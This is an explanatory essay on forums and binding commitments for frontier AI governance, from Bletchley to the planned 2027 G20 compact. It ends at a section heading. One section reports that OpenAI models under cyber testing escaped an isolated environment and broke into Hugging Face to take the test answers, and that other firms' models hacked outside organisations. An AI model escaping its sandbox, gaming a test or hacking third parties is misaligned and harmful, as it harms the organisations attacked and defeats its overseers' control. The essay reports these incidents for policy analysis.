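# Forums for deliberating on frontier AI risk and producing binding commitments

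## Kinds of forum and degrees of binding force

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though people disagree about where the line falls. In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on the dangers of such models, at Bletchley Park. These dangers include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over the systems. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, where companies signed a set of written safety commitments, in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Delegates from more than 100 countries attended the New Delhi summit, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Companies, universities and local authorities have also held their own meetings. Most of these meetings produce a text, but few of the texts give anyone the power to act if a signatory ignores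 them. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called a global treaty "a distant dream" and judged the international efforts up to February 2026 to be limited and non-binding.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the maker breaks it. A binding commitment is a promise or rule that someone has the legal power to enforce against whoever breaks it. Who takes part in a forum does not determine how binding its result is, though arguments about the right forum for frontier AI often conflate the two questions. A closed meeting of diplomats can produce a treaty with inspectors, while even a well-run assembly of ordinary residents can produce a report that a minister ignores.

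### Who gets in, who sets the question, what the public sees

*Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (Fung 2006) classifies forums by who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority their conclusions carry. It orders participants from the most exclusive group to the most inclusive: expert officials, elected politicians, paid representatives of interest groups, unpaid people with a deep interest, people chosen by lottery, and anyone who wants to attend. Open meetings are not necessarily representative, because the people who attend tend to be richer, better educated and firmer in their views than those who stay at home.

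In forums on AI, control over the question and the published record deserves as much attention as the choice of participants, because a convener who controls both can steer the result without excluding anyone.

| Forum | Who gets in | Who sets the question | What the public sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government summit | Guests of the host government | The host, after talks with other governments | A closing statement | G7 at Évian, June 2026 |
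| Company accord | Firms willing to sign | The firms, sometimes with a government | The signed text | White House accord, September 2026 |
| Stakeholder assembly | Organised groups and professionals | The convener | A report, often in the convener's words | Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, spring 2026 |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents, by lottery | The authority that commissions it | The members' recommendations | Residents' assembly, Liverpool City Region |
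| Legislature | Elected members | The members and the government | Bills, debates, votes | US Congress capping a pollutant |
| Treaty conference | State delegations | States, through an agreed mandate | The final text; much of the bargaining stays private | Rome conference on an international criminal court, 1998 |

A host's choice of guests can change the character of a summit. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe France's decision to invite AI executives to the G7 at Évian as unprecedented. The executives included the heads of companies that the leaders might one day have to regulate. France invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, and the leaders discussed regulation with business guests over a working lunch.

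Three weeks later the United Nations went to the other extreme with its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, which seated all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. Six months of consultations beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries short of expertise and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. A meeting of governments alone would probably have drawn a different agenda from the same consultation.

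The company accord in the table is the one six developers signed at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Of the forums, only legislatures and treaty conferences can make law. They can also loosen it, as the European Union did in 2026 when it postponed its AI Act's duties on high-risk systems by 16 months.

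Stakeholder assemblies and citizens' assemblies differ in whom their participants speak for. They are easily confused because both have round tables, facilitators, expert briefings and a final list of recommendations. *Stakeholder and Citizen Roles in Public Deliberation* (Kahane, Loptson and colleagues, 2013) uses "stakeholder" for the representative of a formally constituted group with a collective interest, and "citizen" for a person who takes part without any such affiliation, whatever their legal nationality. The same person could take either role. A woman sent by her union arrives with a position and has to explain herself when she returns, but if she were chosen by lottery, she could change her mind without having to justify it to anyone.

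Organised groups bring research staff, knowledge of earlier policy disputes and an ability to spot biased briefing papers, all of which randomly selected residents may lack. Some can also block the outcome, which is a practical reason to include them. But somebody has to choose the groups, and Kahane and colleagues warn that governments work from lists of those they already consult and favour the ones with a reputation for being reasonable. In Alberta, environmental consultations regularly included Ducks Unlimited and the Pembina Institute, whose reputation for reasonableness could make them look co-opted to other environmentalists. A ministry deciding which AI safety charities to invite has the same problem. With a lottery, the convener does not choose the individual participants. Chwalisz, in work for the OECD, found that random selection produces a more diverse group than any other recruitment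 method, though never a statistically perfect one.

The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange was a stakeholder assembly, and its organisers called it one. For a day, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic society and the wider public discussed AI policy at 13 tables. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) lists the 16 recommendations that followed. It notes that the university presents them and that they are not a verbatim record of what participants produced, so the convener wrote the final text. One recommendation was that the British government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI, and the university led with it in its announcement, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The call came from a gathering of mostly professional participants, although someone who read only the headline could think a citizens' assembly had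 met. Liverpool City Region held a residents' assembly on a similar subject, which Beckett and Fryer-Smith's *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (2025) covers.

Fung's scale of authority runs from forums that affect only their participants to forums that make the decision themselves. Assemblies of both types usually fall in the middle because they advise, and their openness has not given them the power to bind anyone.

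### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out the standard way to measure how strongly a commitment binds, using three properties. Obligation means that a party is legally bound by the commitment, so its behaviour is open to legal claims and legal argument. Precision means that the rule leaves little doubt about what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court, an arbitrator or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and possibly add to it.

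Each property comes in degrees and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties in quite precise terms and delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, is vague about what counts as a conspiracy "in restraint of trade", but courts have authority to interpret it and have supplied the detail in their rulings.

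Hard law refers to arrangements that score high on obligation, precision and delegation, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the wide range between hard law and arrangements with no legal character. Abbott and colleagues gave obligation the most weight and precision the least when ranking mixed cases. They did not assume that harder law is better, and Abbott and Snidal stress in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that states, firms and activists often prefer softer forms. Soft arrangements can also harden. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound its parties to little more than general exhortations, but two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise and elaborate rules.

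The scale measures the form of a rule, not how strict it is or whether anyone obeys it. A non-binding declaration can have word for word the same content as a treaty. Precision is also a poor guide to strictness. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision can also work against delegation, because a detailed rule leaves a judge less to decide. At the Rome conference, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to limit the new court's discretion.

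Abbott and colleagues also rejected enforcement by a central power as a condition of law, because hardly any international institution would meet it. By their account, the 1963 test ban treaty is law, though it gave no court the authority to hold a nuclear power to it. A commitment on frontier AI could likewise count as law without being enforceable. To be binding in the stricter sense that someone can enforce it against a party in breach, a commitment needs obligation and at least some delegation.

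### One promise in four forms

The promise "we will test models before release" might appear in a summit communiqué as "We recognise the importance of testing advanced models before release." A signed pledge might read, "Each signatory will test every model above an agreed size for cyber and biological risks before release, and will publish a summary." A condition of a government contract might read, "The contractor will deliver the results of the tests in Annex A thirty days before release, failing which the agency may end the contract." A statute might read, "No developer may release a covered model before completing the tests that the regulator prescribes, on pain of a fine of up to $10 million."

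| Form | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communiqué line | None | Very low | None |
| Signed pledge | Low | Fairly high | None |
| Contract condition | High, towards the buyer only | High | Moderate: a court, if one side sues |
| Statute with a fine | High | High, once the regulator has listed the tests | High: regulator and courts |

Nobody could establish that a government had broken the communiqué line, because it doesn't specify which models must be tested, what the tests are, who runs them or what happens when a model fails. Abbott and colleagues put the Group of 7 itself in the bottom row of their ranking, low on every criterion.

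The pledge is better than its score for obligation suggests, because outsiders can tell whether a signatory has kept it. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and other companies signed a similar text at a remote meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November 2026. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models, with non-sensitive test results going into a public directory. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French communiqué contained no timetable and no sanctions. Official legal documents can contain equally weak commitments. An American executive order of June 2026 created a scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The time limit is precise, but the scheme is voluntary, the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing,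 and, as Tanner and colleagues note, it does not directly mention testing.

The contract carries real consequences, but only for companies that want the government's business, and only if the agency chooses to use its rights. The statute applies even to developers who never promised anything. Instead of listing the tests, its drafters could have required "adequate" testing and let a strong regulator decide what is adequate. That law would score lower on precision but might be wiser, given how fast tests of AI models go out of date. Abbott and colleagues, using the Sherman Act as their model, regard many such combinations as virtually equal to fully hard law.

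None of the four versions of the duty to test before release, however binding, addresses harm that occurs during the test. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

These conversions matter because the governance of frontier AI currently relies heavily on soft promises. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software to the European AI Act. Rost included frontier developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems, and rated their institutional design the weakest of the six. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's, but the test behind them is useful. It holds that accountability requires information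 about a company's conduct, a body to which the company must justify that conduct, and consequences if the justification fails. Publishing a promise supplies at most some of the information, but the law offers several ways to supply the rest.

The most direct way to hold a company to a public commitment is the law against deceptive statements. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that tells the public it follows a practice and does not. This works best on precise promises, because vague ones are hard to prove false, and it depends on the agency's willingness to bring cases. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the bodies that would deal with misuse of AI after the White House accord, and Duball noted that the Federal Trade Commission was not on the list.

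Parties can also write a promise into a contract. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements on pre-deployment testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Whether a court would enforce such an agreement depends on its terms. A company's agreement to cooperate may create no legal remedy if the company stops cooperating.

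Governments can also use their purchasing power to strengthen or weaken safety commitments. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders the termination of contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so a company could lose business by sticking to its own safety policy.

Funders can also make policies binding by including them in funding agreements. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples become legally binding when the Bank incorporates them in a loan agreement, and an Inspection Panel supervises compliance, often after complaints from private parties. A government that subsidises computing power could similarly write a developer's safety framework (its published policy for measuring and limiting severe risks) into the subsidy agreement.

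Securities law becomes relevant once a company sells shares. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. Companies are liable for material falsehoods in a prospectus, so claiming to follow a safety framework carries more legal risk there than in a blog post. This liability protects shareholders, who can recover only the money they lost on the shares.

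Finally, a legislature can make a voluntary practice compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each company still writes its own framework, but the state can now penalise violations. General law can also apply to conduct that no voluntary commitment covered. In a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer access and fraud statute and argue that the models' autonomy is not a sufficient defence.

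### Why 2026 brought so many meetings

Some of the year's many meetings were routine. Delhi was the fourth summit in a series, the G7 meets every year, and a General Assembly resolution had already set up the Geneva dialogue. Then, on 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion by an AI agent, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual tendency to refuse reduced, in an environment meant to be isolated. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, used it to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to take them. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether regulation would follow. By 18 September Anthropic,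 Meta and Google had all admitted that some of their models had hacked outside organisations, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). At the General Assembly's high-level week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The White House accord came at the end of September, and Duball traces the safety push behind it to the Hugging Face hack. November's meetings included Macron's remote meeting on the 9th, a summit of EU leaders in Dublin on the 13th, and a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on the 23rd. The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) described the Dublin summit as concerned with competitiveness as well as regulation. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General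 to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that the Bridgetown organisers expected some 150 participants and planned no negotiated outcome.

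## The case for closed summits led by governments

Unlike the Bridgetown organisers, most governments that host an AI summit want it to produce a signed text, and they negotiate that text in private. Their first argument for doing so is that few parties matter. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable models. An agreement that includes those companies and their governments covers most of the danger, whereas a hundred other governments could sign a text without changing how anyone trains a model.

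Defenders also argue that people speak frankly only in private. A diplomat who concedes a point in public has to defend it at home, and an executive who describes a model's weakness in public also informs competitors and hackers. Public events also reward performance. Free Malaysia Today reported that one of the moments that went viral at the New Delhi summit was the awkward refusal of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to hold hands. The claim about frankness is plausible, but outsiders can't test it because the private conversations aren't published.

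A third country can also bring rivals together when neither wants to be seen asking for a meeting. The summit at Bletchley Park produced the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). A committee of the House of Lords had suggested this role for Britain in 2018. *From Turing to Tomorrow* explains that Britain has few other sources of influence, since it lacks the American government's direct influence over the industry, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

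Finally, summits produce agreements quickly. Leaders of the G7 met the heads of AI companies at Évian on 17 June 2026. According to ChannelNews' *Pause IA salue la prise de conscience par le G7 des risques* (2026), Emmanuel Macron afterwards promised a platform on which "a few democracies" would define common standards. Less than five months later, six governments and ten companies had signed a text in Paris. No parliament had to ratify it, which explains the speed and much of the text's weakness.

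### From the host's draft to the released text

The host picks the theme, chooses the guests and has its officials write a first draft of the summit's statement. Other delegations send back changes, and the officials put square brackets around any disputed wording. Negotiators then meet, often several times, to settle it. In the G7 and the G20, each leader is represented in these talks by a personal representative known as a sherpa.

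Officials settle most of the substance long before the leaders arrive. According to Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa quoted in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, the G20's first sherpa meetings, in December or January, and another in March tend to set the framework for what leaders will try to agree at a summit the following autumn. A charity that wants to change the text therefore has to reach the right officials before there is a public draft to criticise.

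How a summit text is released also affects its wording. G20 members normally issue a communiqué by consensus, so a single government can hold up agreement on a sentence. The hosts of the AI summits have instead invited governments to sign a finished text, and a government that dislikes it can decline. This gives the host a reason to keep seeking signatures until the text is released. India's government delayed the release of the New Delhi declaration by a day to maximise the number of signatories.

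### Bletchley and the institutes

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They agreed that the risks of the most advanced AI systems needed urgent, collective attention, but accepted no specific duty to reduce those risks. Most of the world's governments, including Russia's, took no part.

The practical results came from what governments set up around the Bletchley summit. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models, and the United States founded a counterpart, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments at the summit also backed an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2025 edition. *Frente a los riesgos, volver a poner la seguridad*, a TV BUS opinion piece otherwise critical of the summits,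 likens that edition to the work of the UN's climate panel. CFG, a European think tank, cites the report as evidence that the early summits achieved effective coordination.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such institutes in a network. Its first meeting, that November, had a more technical agenda than any leaders' summit. According to a European Commission notice, the institutes would present a prototype of a joint testing exercise and endorse a statement on how to assess the risks of advanced systems. The network has outlasted several changes of government and summit theme. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and governments that signed the Paris text in November 2026 planned to build on its work.

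The institutes are probably the best evidence for the summit series, since they employ people who test models between meetings. But the summits gave the British institute no right to test models, so it depends on companies' cooperation. In September 2026 The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cited reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

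### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

Seoul also produced the most detailed promises of the series, which came from companies. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Three other large Chinese developers, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, did not sign.

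Eight numbered clauses describe what the companies would do.

| Clause | The promise | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | Whether to assess before and during training, and which outside results to consider |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain them, and monitor how close models come | Where the thresholds lie, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
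| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and stop if safeguards cannot bring the risk back down | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to spend |
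| VI | Keep to clauses I to V, and assign people and resources to the task | How to organise internal oversight |
| VII | Report publicly on implementation, and share further detail with trusted bodies such as its home government | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess its risks and its compliance | Whether outsiders take part |

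The most important commitment is Clause IV, in which the companies agree, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Covering development as well as deployment makes this much stronger than a promise about products, because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, and thieves can steal an unreleased model.

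Suppose a company decides that a model would pose an intolerable risk if it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Tests show that a new model can, so the company trains it to refuse such requests, adds a filter, and tests again. It may continue if it concludes that the remaining risk is below the threshold, but it has promised to stop if it concludes that no safeguard will suffice. The company judges its own model at every step, using its own tests and a threshold it set itself.

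By the criteria of Abbott and colleagues, the clauses are fairly precise about procedure, but they impose little obligation and delegate no authority. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they published their reasons. The text is still a considerable achievement for a two-day meeting, because outsiders can use it to ask whether a company has published its thresholds and what it did when a model reached one.

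Governments committed to less than the companies did. As CFG notes, the countries that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement recognised that they had a role in identifying suitable risk thresholds, but China did not sign. CFG proposed that governments use the Paris summit to take the first steps towards common international thresholds, which would have removed the largest area of discretion in the companies' commitments.

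### Paris and New Delhi: more signatures, less safety

France had other priorities for its meeting of February 2025, which it called the AI Action Summit and chaired jointly with India. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement's first signatories included 61 countries, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris : 61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA*. China, India, Japan and the European Union all agreed to it, as ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) reported. The signatories favoured open and ethical AI, warned against market concentration and called for a global dialogue on governance. The summit also launched an observatory, under the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use.

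The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech to attack excessive regulation, and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports wide speculation that the Americans also disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. Britain objected that it did too little. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions of national security. Several other countries from the Bletchley process also did not sign. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* interpreted Britain's refusal as a possible sign that it would defend what Bletchley had begun. That reading is generous, because the refusal put Britain beside the government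 least interested in Bletchley's agenda, but it fits Britain's continued funding of its institute.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI risk, said it almost looked as if the organisers were trying to undo Bletchley. The change of subject continued in New Delhi a year later. Hindustan Times' *India, UK bet on sovereignty to define the AI race* describes how the focus moved from catastrophic risk at Bletchley to the "global AI divide" in Delhi, where the host wanted poorer countries to have a larger share of the technology. Frontier companies also made promises there, to collect anonymised data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. These aims are useful but have little to do with the severe risks that the Seoul commitments addressed.

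Eighty-six countries had signed India's declaration when it came out in February 2026. A month later, *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) put the total at more than 90, including the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The signatories recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

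Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host that summit and host the 2028 one, but Hickok and colleagues found no confirmation. The series has no secretariat to settle such questions, and each host can change the summit's subject.

### The autumn of 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, governments returned to frontier AI risk, the subject of the Bletchley summit, but in smaller groups. Canada gathered like-minded ministers on 18 September. Three days later, during the UN General Assembly, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The 22 leaders backing it include those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the president of the European Commission.

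Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders want developers to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification (establishing whether others keep their promises) and convene governments when a model crosses a defined level of capability. The leaders did not specify those levels, and their proposals are not binding.

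The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. France's absence looks odd because France held the Security Council presidency that month and two days later convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned at the meeting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". It also describes a separate and much narrower deal between Washington and Beijing on AI incidents.

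Macron hosted his own meeting on 9 November, with about 50 participants attending in person or by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments and the September call as part of its groundwork. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies. Five of these, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, were among the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments. The other five were Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

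*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the call, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also attended without signing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported. Germany, Australia, Singapore and Spain, whose leaders had backed the September call, are not among the six signatories either.

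According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focusing on cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. They will also strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to disclose known risks, plan ways to interrupt their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments expect to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

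This goes further than Seoul on information and the duties of governments, but not on risk limits. Developers must have a way to interrupt a model, but the signatories set no common level of risk at which to use it.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to take the question to a larger group, the G20. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and on 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that leaders should agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: human control over AI systems, openness by developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit.

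The British institute supplied much of the argument. Burnham quoted its letter, which warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also reports the institute's judgment that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham had asked for the letter and wanted it to coincide with his appearance before the committee, according to enikos.gr. The timing was political, but a government without its own testers would have had to rely on the companies for such a warning.

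The model is the G20's London summit of 2009, which Gordon Brown hosted during the financial crisis. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) cites the additional $1.1 trillion that leaders pledged there for the world economy. The Compact would be harder to agree. Governments in 2009 were promising money they controlled, to deal with a recession that was hurting all of them. In Manchester, most would be asking two members, the United States and China, to restrain companies that both regard as national assets.

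Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, reported that the American government would press G20 members to create no new institutions for governing AI. Officials announced this before a preparatory meeting in September, three months ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami, so other governments had to negotiate against it from the start. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

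British officials seem to have planned for resistance. Some see technical standards coming first, which companies would largely police themselves, followed by a formal agreement on regulation, which the US, China or both would probably oppose. The institute is due to publish draft standards before Miami, but Andrew Strait, who worked there until August, expects finished ones to take years. If consensus fails, a smaller group could go ahead. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the government wants a regulatory "coalition of the willing".

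The Compact has no text yet, so no country has refused it, but the G20's membership already leaves some countries out. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so neither Norway, which helped to launch the September call, nor Singapore has a seat of its own. The timetable also weakens the argument that summits are fast. Burnham himself told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards.

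A British effort has moved faster but produced less. On 4 December King Charles hosted executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles. Under the principles, developers and deployers share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". According to The National, the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

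### Wide signature and weak text

Critics say that hosts weaken the wording to get more signatures. A government signs only what it can accept, so a host who wants every government to sign has to write a text that the least willing will accept. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 but signed the Delhi declaration in 2026. Its position on governance had not changed, since Kratsios, who led its delegation in Delhi, said there that "We totally reject global governance of AI." It could sign because the declaration contained very little that it opposed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that such wide endorsement, especially by the Americans, was a sign that the industry approved of the agenda. She called the result "another round of generic voluntary promises".

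Small groups of governments can agree to closer cooperation than large ones. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will share sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). A group of 86 governments would seem unlikely to agree to such terms.

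However, limiting a summit to a few governments does not guarantee strong commitments. Only six governments had to agree on the Paris Call, yet CeSIA, a French non-profit that works on major AI risks, said that it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. In September 2025, CeSIA had already promoted a Global Call for international "red lines", limits that no developer or government may cross, arguing that separate national efforts cannot manage a technology that crosses borders (CeSIA, 2025). The Paris Call sets no common limits, and the Élysée's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

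Macron said the meeting had "secured commitments from everyone on three priorities": independent assessment, shared alerts and the accountability of developers (translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). A defender could add that common tests have to come before common limits, because governments that measure a risk differently cannot agree on how much of it to allow. This is a fair answer to the complaint about limits, but it does not explain the missing timetable.

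The trade-off also seems to apply to the September call. Its 22 leaders asked for mandatory testing and perhaps a UN institution, but most of the burden would fall on parties that did not sign. None of the countries named as signatories is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so their leaders could make strong demands with little burden on themselves. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline, and France has its own AI company, Mistral AI, to consider.

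Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and safety campaigner, gave the best defence of a weak text. He told AFP that the Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any commitments at all mattered most. He said countries should now build on them to develop binding legal commitments that protect their peoples. The ozone treaties became stricter in this way, and there is a partial example in AI. Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025 California required large developers to publish and follow one. The summit may not have caused the law, but legislators had an existing practice to write into it.

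Russell's argument depends on someone taking the next step, but weak wording can also help those who don't want to take it. Stan observes that the G20 cannot compel anybody, yet governments cite its language when they act at home. The same is true of Delhi, so a minister who wants to leave the industry alone can now quote 86 governments on the importance of industry-led voluntary measures. Delay also does harm. After the Paris summit, Parmy Olson recalled in the Deccan Herald that thousands of people died in cars before seatbelts became mandatory in the 1960s.

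### Guests without influence

The other main complaint is that governments invite civil society groups but do not listen to them. Hickok and colleagues, who organised a side event in Delhi for more than 400 people, describe a "participation paradox" in which civil society speaks on more and more panels while governments keep control of the agenda and the outcome. Few civil society groups attended the Bletchley summit. In Paris they sat on a steering committee and in working groups, but the results were mixed and their access to the main summit was restricted. India went further, with accredited events, expert groups and admission for the general public, but it did not admit civil society on the day the prime minister spoke. None of this connected the groups' discussions to the negotiation of the declaration.

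Defenders can reply that closed negotiations are supposed to work this way. If participants need a small group to speak candidly, adding advocates who will report back to their members would make them more guarded. Outsiders can also contribute in other ways. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, took part in Macron's meeting, as did representatives of civil society, and LawZero, the safety organisation he founded, is one of the research groups supporting the Paris Call.

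The reply would be stronger if hosts applied the rule to everyone, but they regularly make room for companies. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended a session of the G20's preparatory meeting in person in September, and Elon Musk joined by video. At that session, the American hosts argued against new oversight bodies. Executives should be present when their companies are making promises, as in Seoul, because nobody else can make those promises for them. It is much harder to justify including them when governments are discussing whether to regulate their companies, if the groups that speak for the public are excluded.

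Some of the changes Hickok and colleagues ask for would still let officials bargain in private. These include a permanent secretariat, an open process for choosing hosts and a way of tracking what happens to each summit's commitments. A host could not easily cite the need for frank talk as a reason to withhold even a list of past commitments and their current status.

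## The case for agreements among the companies themselves

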